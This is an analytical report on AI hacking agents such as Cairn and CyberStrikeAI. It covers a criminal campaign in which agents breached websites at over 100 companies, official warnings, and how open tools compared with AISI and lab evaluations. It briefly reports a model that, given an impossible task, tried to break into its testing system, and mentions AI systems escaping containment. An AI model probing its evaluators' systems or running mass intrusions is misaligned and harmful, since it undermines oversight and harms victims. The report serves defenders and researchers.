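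People control Cairn through a web-based control panel, and many left theirs open to anyone who found it. Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, went looking for open panels after another company, Gambit Security, reported in September that a criminal had used Cairn, Strix and a third program called Hermes. From about 2 October he found more than 20 that he judged likely malicious, and he could watch the agents at work. He also found panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were exposing their clients' security weaknesses to strangers.

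The busiest operator wrote in Chinese. Reuters reviewed the activity and identified victims whom Fagerland had left unnamed. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports breaches at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, dates the campaign's start to 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

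The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland thinks the operator had largely automated the supply of targets too. A typical task described the targets as confirmed shopping sites with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where a program had already checked that a visitor could place an order.

Projects that reached their goal ran for just under 23 hours on average. A hundred of them in three weeks would total about 2,300 hours, or four or five running at once on average. If the failed projects ran for as long, about 55 projects would have been running at once.

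Some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience. In one case they found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected to it. After hours of trial and error on one of those systems, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Most tools failed at long, multi-step attacks like this in the 2025 and early 2026 tests, though the evidence that this one succeeded is the agents' own report.

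### One site in twelve

Dividing 100 companies by 1,200 sites gives a success rate of about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because some projects were probably still running when Reuters counted, and a company with several breached sites counts only once. It could also be lower, because agents sometimes falsely report success.

NorForge or the victims have confirmed only four or five of the break-ins. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that NorForge verified one itself, at a hardware-parts vendor, by reaching a program that the intruder had left on the website. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents to Reuters, while Cummins was still investigating. The total depends on whether the vendor was one of the two smaller businesses. Most of the other victims did not reply to Reuters, which is weak evidence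 either way.

An 8% success rate is consistent with the scores near 100% on the XBOW benchmark. Every XBOW application contains a flaw, but nobody knows how many of the 1,200 shops had one that an outsider could exploit. The agents found most of these shops if there were 120, but missed five out of six if there were 600. Skilled people would have to test the same sites to find out.

The sites' defences are also unknown. The typical task selected shops by traffic and a working checkout, which suggests the operator did not pick only easy targets. But a breach of a well-known company's website is not necessarily a breach of its main systems. SharkNinja said the intruder reached a standalone site with product support information, and the Cummins site was part of an outside vendor's operation. Reuters could not establish how much data the intruder took, if any.

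The cost is even less certain. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per success and about $4 per attempt. According to EconoTimes, the panels showed no token totals to check this against. The estimate looks low compared with the Virginia study, in which the newer PentestGPT agent spent about $6 on a 27-minute break-in with Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, 23 hours would cost about $300, before counting any failed attempts. The campaign seems to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so cheaper models could explain the difference, as could long waits between steps. The $50 also excludes servers and the operator's time.

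Somebody still chose the kind of target, set up the automated supply of tasks and ran 14 control panels, so Reuters' statement that the hacker did "almost none of the work" may be true of the individual break-ins but not of the whole operation. Cairn also lets a person add hints during an attack, and neither Reuters nor NorForge reports how many times this operator did so. NorForge refers to the people behind the panels as a group, so Reuters' single hacker may have been several people.

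Fagerland could watch only criminals who had failed to secure their panels. He saw no obvious activity by states, but he assumes their hackers know how to secure theirs. More careful operators might succeed more often, or less often if they attack harder targets.

### Other attacks

*AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups misused Cairn for theft and to gain lasting access to systems. One operator whom Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data. Another told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but the instruction is not evidence that the theft took place.

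Gambit Security's September case provides firmer evidence of harm. Claims Journal reports that agents helped a criminal breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. This appears to be the same case in which Gambit found Strix and Cairn on the attacker's server. If so, it links Strix, the most starred of the tools, to the theft, but doesn't show how much Strix contributed.

Several larger organisations then described attacks that used AI penetration testing tools, which some of them call "agentic offensive frameworks". Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its security subsidiary Mandiant, is mainly about the tool ARTEX. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers research by the security company TrendAI. The Hacker News also summarises reports by the Russian security company Kaspersky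 and the Italian and Swiss agencies. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) summarises a joint alert by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Canadian counterpart.

| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Tools named | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | October | CyberStrikeAI | 44 agents, against targets in Japan |
| Google and Mandiant | 30 October | ARTEX and similar tools | Highly automated intrusions |
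| Kaspersky | November | CyberStrikeAI | Attacks on education organisations in Africa and Latin America |
| Italian and Swiss agencies | November | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI, DeepSeek Harness | Automated attacks on organisations |
| CISA and Canada's Cyber Centre | 30 November | ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI | "Numerous incidents" at US public bodies and critical infrastructure |

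Kaspersky's case is the most informative about capability. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in, then took control of the victim's whole domain. In the February 2026 tests by Deng and colleagues, none of the five older tools compromised more than two of the five servers on the practice network GOAD. But Kaspersky's finding covers attacks that succeeded, so it gives no success rate to compare with those tests.

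The agencies differ on what is new. CSIRT Italia, the Italian incident response team, stresses that agents combined minor flaws into complex attacks and wrote malicious code on the spot to get past defences. CISA says the tools change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they exploit, but let attackers work faster, hit more victims and try more routes into each one. Both could be right, since an agent can combine familiar weaknesses in ways few people would have had the patience to try.

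CISA published no details of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell which tool was used in a particular break-in or which underlying model the tool ran on. The official lists are good evidence that attackers used PentAGI and HexStrike AI, but very weak evidence of how well the tools worked. Reuters mentions that the intelligence company Bitsight has followed discussions among criminals about autonomous agents, but these are even weaker evidence because they do not show that anyone broke into anything.

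None of these lists includes PentestGPT, CAI or Shannon. Criminals may prefer other tools, but investigators may also find some tools more easily than others. Fagerland found Cairn because its control panels were visible on the internet, and a program that runs only from the command line would not have appeared in his search.

The same problem affects the Swiss cybersecurity centre's finding that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, because some of those agents may belong to legitimate testers. Still, the general trend is hard to dispute. LeMagIT's *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (2026) describes a wave of attacks that began in Asia in September and was still spreading at the start of December. By mid-November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with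 many agents. Google, Kaspersky, TrendAI and NorForge sell security services, so they gain when companies worry about such attacks, but CISA and the European agencies have no product to sell.

### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI's project page told users to attack only systems they owned or had permission to test. The program could not enforce this, because an agent has no reliable way to check who owns a website or whether the owner has agreed to a test.

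ThreatBook bought the project in late September 2026, and TrendAI's findings on the attacks in Japan became public in October. In late November, after Kaspersky's report and the Swiss and Italian warnings, ThreatBook announced that it was immediately discontinuing the open-source version and had permanently removed it from GitHub. The project had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks before its removal, according to The Hacker News.

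The withdrawal had limited effect because deleting the original does not delete its forks. The Hacker News found that independent copies were still available after ThreatBook's announcement. Other people will have copies on their own computers, which neither ThreatBook nor GitHub can delete. An attacker needs only one working copy, so the forks matter even if most of the 1,300 are idle.

ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of any copies they found. Someone could add hidden code to a fork and gain access to everything an honest tester attacks with it. The withdrawal removed the most trustworthy source of the program but left copies in circulation. It should have some effect over time because the copies will no longer receive ThreatBook's improvements, though other developers can continue the work, as one did with Cyber-AutoAgent.

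### Should developers release such tools?

Defenders of open release argue that companies need to find their weaknesses before criminals do, and that most cannot afford frequent tests by human testers. Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate tests among the open Cairn panels, which gives this argument some support. If the developers had kept Cairn private, those testers would not have had it either.

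A second argument is that most of the capability comes from the underlying models, so withholding a scaffold would achieve little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each generation of models outperformed the last with the same token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator.

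Attackers have also managed without a ready-made hacking agent. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, the operators chose their targets and built a framework around Claude Code. In a case from September 2026, a thief broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled an agent from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agent compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had broken into seven organisations with the help of Cursor, an ordinary coding assistant.

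Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. The total combines attacks by people with cases in which AI systems escaped their containment, so it is less useful here.

The counterargument is that these early attackers had skills that many criminals lack. The security company Irregular points out in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the spies in Anthropic's case used familiar open-source security programs and put their effort into connecting them to Claude. Cairn and CyberStrikeAI do much of that connecting work for free. CSIRT Italia similarly argues that agents let even loosely organised attackers reach a level that used to require skilled people and money.

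Data on ordinary criminals suggests that they used AI much more to prepare attacks than to carry out the later stages. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that had misused its models and found that 67.3% used AI for preparation, such as writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. A free agent that handles the later stages could help some of the first group do this too, although many of them may never have wanted to. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that the sophistication of attackers' AI use varied widely with how much they knew. So skill still mattered, and a tool that supplies some of it could help less skilled attackers.

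RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that Claude Code can now write and run attack scripts on request, which makes specialised tools less necessary. But it notes that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, though chatbots can help them do it. Any advantage that ready-made tools give novices is therefore probably shrinking.

Settling the dispute would require knowing what the same attackers would have achieved with the same models but no free hacking agent, and nobody has run that test with novices. The closest evidence is the comparison by Peng and colleagues, in which two general coding assistants beat nine of 13 specialised tools under the same or similar conditions. That suggests that a ready-made agent does little to improve an attacker's chance of breaking into a particular website. It may do more to increase the number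 of websites an attacker can try. The Cairn operator kept many projects going at once, each with its own goal and record of progress, and a novice with a coding assistant would have had to build a system for doing that.

Working on this scale also helps attackers more than defenders. A thief can fail at eleven sites and still profit from the twelfth, and loses little if an agent reports a break-in that never happened. The owner of a single shop needs to know about every serious flaw, has to pay someone to check the false reports, and is no safer until someone fixes the real ones. Developers could try to make mass attacks less convenient while keeping the tools useful to owners, for example by leaving out features that manage hundreds of unrelated targets. But anyone with the source code could put those features back, and a coding assistant would make that easier.

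## Did the tools give an independent warning of rising capability?

The tools gave only a partial independent warning. In the spring of 2025, contests with outside scoring gave a good public estimate of AI's hacking ability, more than six months before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar one. But most developers scored their own tools on the same few sets of targets, and by 2026 AISI, which could test some models before release, was ahead of them. There is little evidence that any laboratory or government changed a decision because of a tool's score.

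### Five kinds of independence

A test of a hacking agent can be independent in some respects and not in others, depending on who built the agent, who paid, whose model it used, whose targets it attacked and who scored the result. The table gives these details for three results from open tools and two official ones. A *system card* is the report a laboratory publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

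| Test | Builder of the agent | Who paid | Underlying model | Targets | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT's first benchmark, 2023 | Mostly university researchers | Unclear | OpenAI's | Public practice machines | The builders |
| CAI's comparison with people, 2025 | Alias Robotics | Alias Robotics and the European Innovation Council | Best of several | Mostly public exercises, some of the company's own | The builders |
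| CAI in AI vs Humans, 2025 | Alias Robotics | As above; Palisade Research paid the prizes | Anthropic's | New challenges from Hack The Box | The organisers |
| OpenAI's o1 system card, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's | CTF challenges | OpenAI |
| AISI's hacking tests, since 2023 | AISI | UK government | Several laboratories' | AISI's own test suite | AISI |

A test that uses a laboratory's model can still be independent if the laboratory has no say in the test. The test has to use the model because people want to measure the model's ability, just as a car test needs a car from the manufacturer.

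However, laboratories have some influence over hacking tests. They decide who can use a model and when, and their safeguards can lower its score without any change in its skill, because a simple count of successes does not distinguish refusals from failures. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, who built the benchmark BountyBench from rewarded bug reports on real software, found that OpenAI's Codex refused on safety grounds 11.2% of the time, while the other four agents they tested never refused.

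Testers can avoid these restrictions by using models whose weights anyone can download, but those models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests the gap had been six to ten months.

Shared targets are a bigger problem, because a giveaway page title or a published solution can raise every developer's score at once. If ten developers report high scores on the 104 XBOW applications, those scores are not ten independent confirmations. Developers now also train agents on CTF platforms, as He and colleagues point out, rewarding the model each time it succeeds. A higher score on CTF challenges may only show that the model has practised on similar ones. Laboratories have the same problem. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low cybersecurity risk after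 testing it on 172 hacking competition challenges, many of which have published solutions. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them.

It is a problem when builders score their own tools, because they choose which results to emphasise. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with people on 54 challenges, using the fastest person and the best-performing combination of model and agent design for each. Their headline speedup of 11 is the total human time divided by CAI's total time. Almost ten days of the human time, two-thirds of the total, came from challenges rated "very easy", so the timer may have kept running for some people while they did other things. Without those challenges, the speedup falls to 3.8. CAI was slightly slower than people on the easy and hard challenges, and took about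 one and a half times as long on those rated "insane". The paper's tables contain all these figures, but the abstract gives only the overall speedup of 11 and the maximum of 3,600.

Builders' claims can also become stronger when repeated. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) write that CAI was "consistently solving challenges 37% faster than elite human teams", but the 37% comes from the Dragos contest alone. They also write that AWS, Huawei and TikTok adopted PentestGPT, whereas the PentestGPT paper called them industry partners.

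### Why outside testers can see more

The best argument for the tools is that official testers may underestimate a model by using it badly. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance *elicitation*. Petrov and Volkov describe two cases in which better elicitation raised scores. On Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the original scores were 5% for one kind of memory error and 24% for a more advanced kind. Project Zero, a security team at Google, raised these to 100% and 76% by modifying the agent. On another benchmark, InterCode-CTF, Palisade's researchers raised the best score from 40% to 92% in five weeks. Some of that gain may have come from the model rather than better elicitation, because they used GPT-4o, which came out after the benchmark's 2023 paper.

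AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern in ordinary programming. On a software benchmark, agents with the best outside scaffolds reliably beat the best models with minimal scaffolds. The advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since narrowed. Outside developers can therefore bring out abilities that a basic official test misses, though this may matter less as models improve.

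Open tools are well suited to finding such abilities because anyone can connect a new model on the day of its release, publish a dated result and share the code so that others can repeat the test. David and Gervais, for example, published MAPTA's results with GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the model came out. Their university does not sell language models, and they needed no special permission from OpenAI.

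The two Hack The Box contests of March 2025 provide the strongest evidence, because the challenges were new and the organisers kept the score. Petrov and Volkov used the results of the larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse, to estimate AI's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that AI completes half the time. The estimate was about one hour of work for the median participant.

The contest organisers published this in May 2025. In December, AISI's first public report on trends estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Hack The Box timed participants from opening a challenge to submitting the flag, while AISI relied on experts' estimates. The close match may be partly luck, but the organisers and AISI reached similar results with different agents and challenges.

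### Why the scores made a poor trend

The main argument against treating the tools as an independent warning is that their developers often changed the model, scaffold, number of attempts and set of targets between one score and the next. The scores therefore can't show how fast ability was rising.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, every model has the same simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that these limits understate what models can do, but they make results from different years comparable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, this time for tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

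The company behind CAI has published something comparable, in which Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues ran models released since early 2024 on the same 33 Cybench challenges, with the same limits on time, steps and spending. Most models improved rapidly, and the company's own rose from 18% in May 2025 to 76% in January 2026. This is a better design than comparing headline scores, but the chart highlights a product the company sells. The test also relies on counting flags, which Milner and colleagues found especially unreliable on Cybench.

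Commercial motives also affect which results become public. Palisade invited nine companies that make AI hacking tools to AI vs Humans, expecting them to welcome the publicity. None took part, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the companies had no need to prove their products in public, or preferred to rely on bug bounty rankings. The public saw the companies' own scores and few that outsiders had checked. Alias Robotics deserves some credit for volunteering CAI without an invitation.

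The saturation of the tests is a weaker objection, because official testers have the same problem. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". But AISI had already built simulated networks as harder tests, while many open projects were still reporting scores on the XBOW set.

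AISI is not fully independent either. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), laboratories give it access to unreleased models at their own discretion and can withdraw that access at any time. If a laboratory refuses, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Developers of open tools don't need laboratories to cooperate, because they test models that are already on sale.

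### The tools and the official tests, side by side

The official results in the next table come from system cards and AISI. OpenAI (2024) published the card for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the first model to take over one of AISI's simulated networks completely, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes AISI's later tests.

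| Period | Open tools | Official tests | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | August: PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved 8 of 13 machines, with a person running the commands | Late in the year: models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks (AISI) | The tool, but the scores are not comparable |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | March: CAI solved 19 of 20 and 20 of 62 new contest challenges | December: o1 solved 46% of high-school, 13% of college and 13% of professional challenges (OpenAI) | No comparison possible: different models and challenges |
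| 2025 | May: time horizon of about an hour, from contest results | December: over an hour by mid-2025 (AISI) | The contest estimate; the results match |
| August 2025 | MAPTA with GPT-5 solved 80 of 104 XBOW challenges | GPT-5 was about level with the older o3 (OpenAI) | Neither showed a jump |
| February to April 2026 | February: PentestGPT v2 took over 4 of 5 servers on a practice network | April: Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI) | Close in time; the networks differ |
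| Summer and autumn 2026 | September: the newer PentestGPT agent solved three old practice machines | By summer: two models took over the simulated network consistently (Epoch AI) | The official tests |

In 2023 the tools were ahead of official testing, partly because there was little of it. Deng and colleagues posted their PentestGPT results in August, and AISI began its evaluations in November. PentestGPT had a skilled operator, five attempts per machine and public targets, so its much higher score is not directly comparable with AISI's 9%.

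The o1 card shows that an official score could mislead. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each challenge, but it solved only 13% of the college-level ones, compared with 25% for the earlier o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. Anyone relying on these two scores alone would have concluded that capability was falling, three months before AI teams surprised the contests' organisers.

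#### Did laboratories hide their models' abilities?

In April 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues went further and accused the large laboratories of deliberately running weak tests to protect their commercial interests. Their main example was o3-mini. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated its cybersecurity risk as low, but the model solved 14 of 23 challenges when they ran it in CAI.

Their evidence does not support the accusation. They complained that laboratories often deny models tools and limit them to a single reply, but OpenAI had let o1 use the security programs in Kali Linux for up to 60 rounds per attempt. Their own test of o3-mini was hardly more elaborate, with one prompt, one tool and up to 100 rounds. The model solved none of the hard challenges. OpenAI's standard was whether a model significantly advanced the exploitation of real systems, and a model can solve many exercises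 without doing that.

They also quoted OpenAI's caveat that its scores were probably "lower bounds", and took it as a hint of deliberate underreporting. The caveat reads more naturally as a warning not to rely too much on the scores, because a company trying to hide its models' abilities would have had little reason to include it.

GPT-5 is a better example of a laboratory missing a rise in capability. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model did about as well as o3 on CTF challenges and could not solve any simulated network without help. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that switching to GPT-5 raised XBOW's success rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. The new version also broke into nearly twice as many live targets from HackerOne in the same time. For one type of flaw, false positives fell from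 18% to zero.

De Moor and Ziegler argued that XBOW's tools and its team of specialised agents had brought out abilities the model did not show alone, and they did not dispute OpenAI's findings. The comparison is also indirect, because XBOW had previously used a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, not o3. They write, however, that o3 had not helped much. XBOW was advertising a product, and outsiders could not repeat the test because its agent is closed.

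The open tools could not confirm the jump at the time. MAPTA's high score with GPT-5 did not show whether an older model would have done worse. Deng and colleagues tested unchanged tools and found that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, but their results appeared in February 2026, six months after XBOW's report, and did not include o3. The same paper reported PentestGPT v2's strong results in a live Hack The Box season that had ended the previous August, and a delay of half a year leaves public code of little use as an early warning.

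#### Restricted models

The tools fell further behind when laboratories stopped releasing their strongest models to everyone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it, including AISI. The model completed 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. On a simulated company network that AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to take over, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview took over that network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten.

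Most developers of open tools could not run the model, so they could not have given this warning however well they designed their tests. Lovelace and colleagues' September comparison of two PentestGPT generations on three old practice machines was useful for studying how agents fail, but by then it was already clear that AI could carry out long attacks.

### "Remains distant"

Some of the tools' developers also made forecasts. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant". About seven months later, agents running on Cairn began their mass break-ins. Deng and colleagues had something more demanding in mind than these break-ins, although their forecast looks badly wrong in light of them.

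They gave three reasons for it. First, agents could not invent attacks that followed no documented pattern, as v2's failure on PlayerTwo's custom protocol had shown. Second, agents could not recognise deception, such as a *honeypot* (a fake system that defenders set up to attract intruders). Third, agents could not keep up a campaign for weeks and connect findings from separate sessions, as human testers do.

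The Cairn break-ins do not clearly contradict any of these. The successful projects took about a day, not weeks, CISA saw no new techniques in attacks with such tools, and there is no public evidence that the victims used honeypots. A thief who can move on to the next shop does not need most of the abilities that a thorough professional test requires. The forecast was therefore defensible about penetration testing but misleading as a guide to danger, because a shop owner who took "distant" to mean years of safety would have been wrong before the end of 2026.

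Two of the three barriers also weakened during the year. Epoch AI describes a Mythos model building an exploit more reliable than the best earlier human attempts, which suggests some ability to go beyond known examples. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently completed network attacks that would take experts several working days, which is still short of several weeks. But CyberScoop reports that XBOW judged Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them.

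Deception remains largely untested. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. When testers accidentally gave one model an impossible challenge, it tried to get into the testing system and triggered a security alert, so an agent capable of an unexpected attack could still fail to avoid detection.

Deng and colleagues were inconsistent about how long the barriers would last. They called the remaining failures "irreducible" and wrote that better tools or prompts could not fix them, but elsewhere allowed that future models might. For most companies, the more useful warning was their statement that v2's success on all eight easy and medium machines in the live season suggested "readiness for deployment on typical enterprise targets".

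"Distant" also gives no date, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast would fail. Alias Robotics' 2025 CAI paper, by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, was more specific. It also called full autonomy premature, but predicted that AI testing tools would outnumber human penetration testers in mainstream security work by 2028. People will be able to check this if they agree on how to count tools. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), a Palisade paper, described the trend more clearly. It stated that AI could not yet conduct full cyber operations on its own, but had progressed from breaking into single services to whole computers and then small networks, and that progress was accelerating.

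### Who listened?

Other researchers noticed the tools but did not always examine the numbers. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite PentestGPT's 228.6% gain as evidence that AI agents increase attackers' capability, without mentioning that the baseline was the weaker GPT-3.5. The gain over plain GPT-4 was 58.6%, a fairer figure and the one that He and colleagues use. Lovelace and colleagues used PentestGPT itself to track the rise in capability, and they recommend its sub-task scoring to defenders who want to do the same.

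Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and three agents of their own on their benchmark BountyBench, but none of the open penetration testing tools. Their announcement doesn't cite those tools either, though it cites a US government hacking competition, a Google project and the benchmark Cybench. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that researchers could measure hacking ability with general assistants and a simple scaffold.

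Laboratories showed a few signs of interest. Palisade invited two to AI vs Humans, and one accepted. In April 2026 XBOW wrote that it had been in a select group with access to GPT-5.5 in the weeks before release. OpenAI evidently saw some value in letting a penetration testing company try the model early, perhaps partly for publicity. But early access does not show that XBOW's findings affected the release, and XBOW's product is not open source.

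The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test o3 and o4-mini, and concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a hacking tool. OpenAI placed both below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Irregular is an outside company, but its collaboration with OpenAI means the testing was not fully independent.

Governments responded more visibly, but mainly after attacks. CISA and the Italian and Swiss agencies named several of the tools in their November 2026 warnings because criminals had used them, not because of their benchmark scores. In April, AISI had announced that it would track how well AI penetration testing works on real systems. Developers of open tools could help with that, but AISI gave its own test results as the reason for the plan.

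This evidence does not show whether any tool's score influenced a laboratory's safety policy, a release decision or a law. A full search of safety frameworks, system cards and government reports might find citations to the tools, and staff may have followed them without saying so publicly.

Without the tools, the public would still have known most of what it knew by 2026 about AI's offensive capability. AISI was publishing detailed results. The research group METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, which was close to AISI's estimate for hacking tasks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on the Mythos models, including benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

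Losing the tools' results would have mattered more between 2023 and mid-2025. PentestGPT's first paper described in detail where models failed at hacking, and it came out before AISI had started testing. The AI results in AI vs Humans would have been surprising even without CAI, because Claude Code performed as well as CAI did. But CAI was far ahead of the other agents in Cyber Apocalypse, and without it Petrov and Volkov would probably have estimated AI's time horizon at well below an hour.
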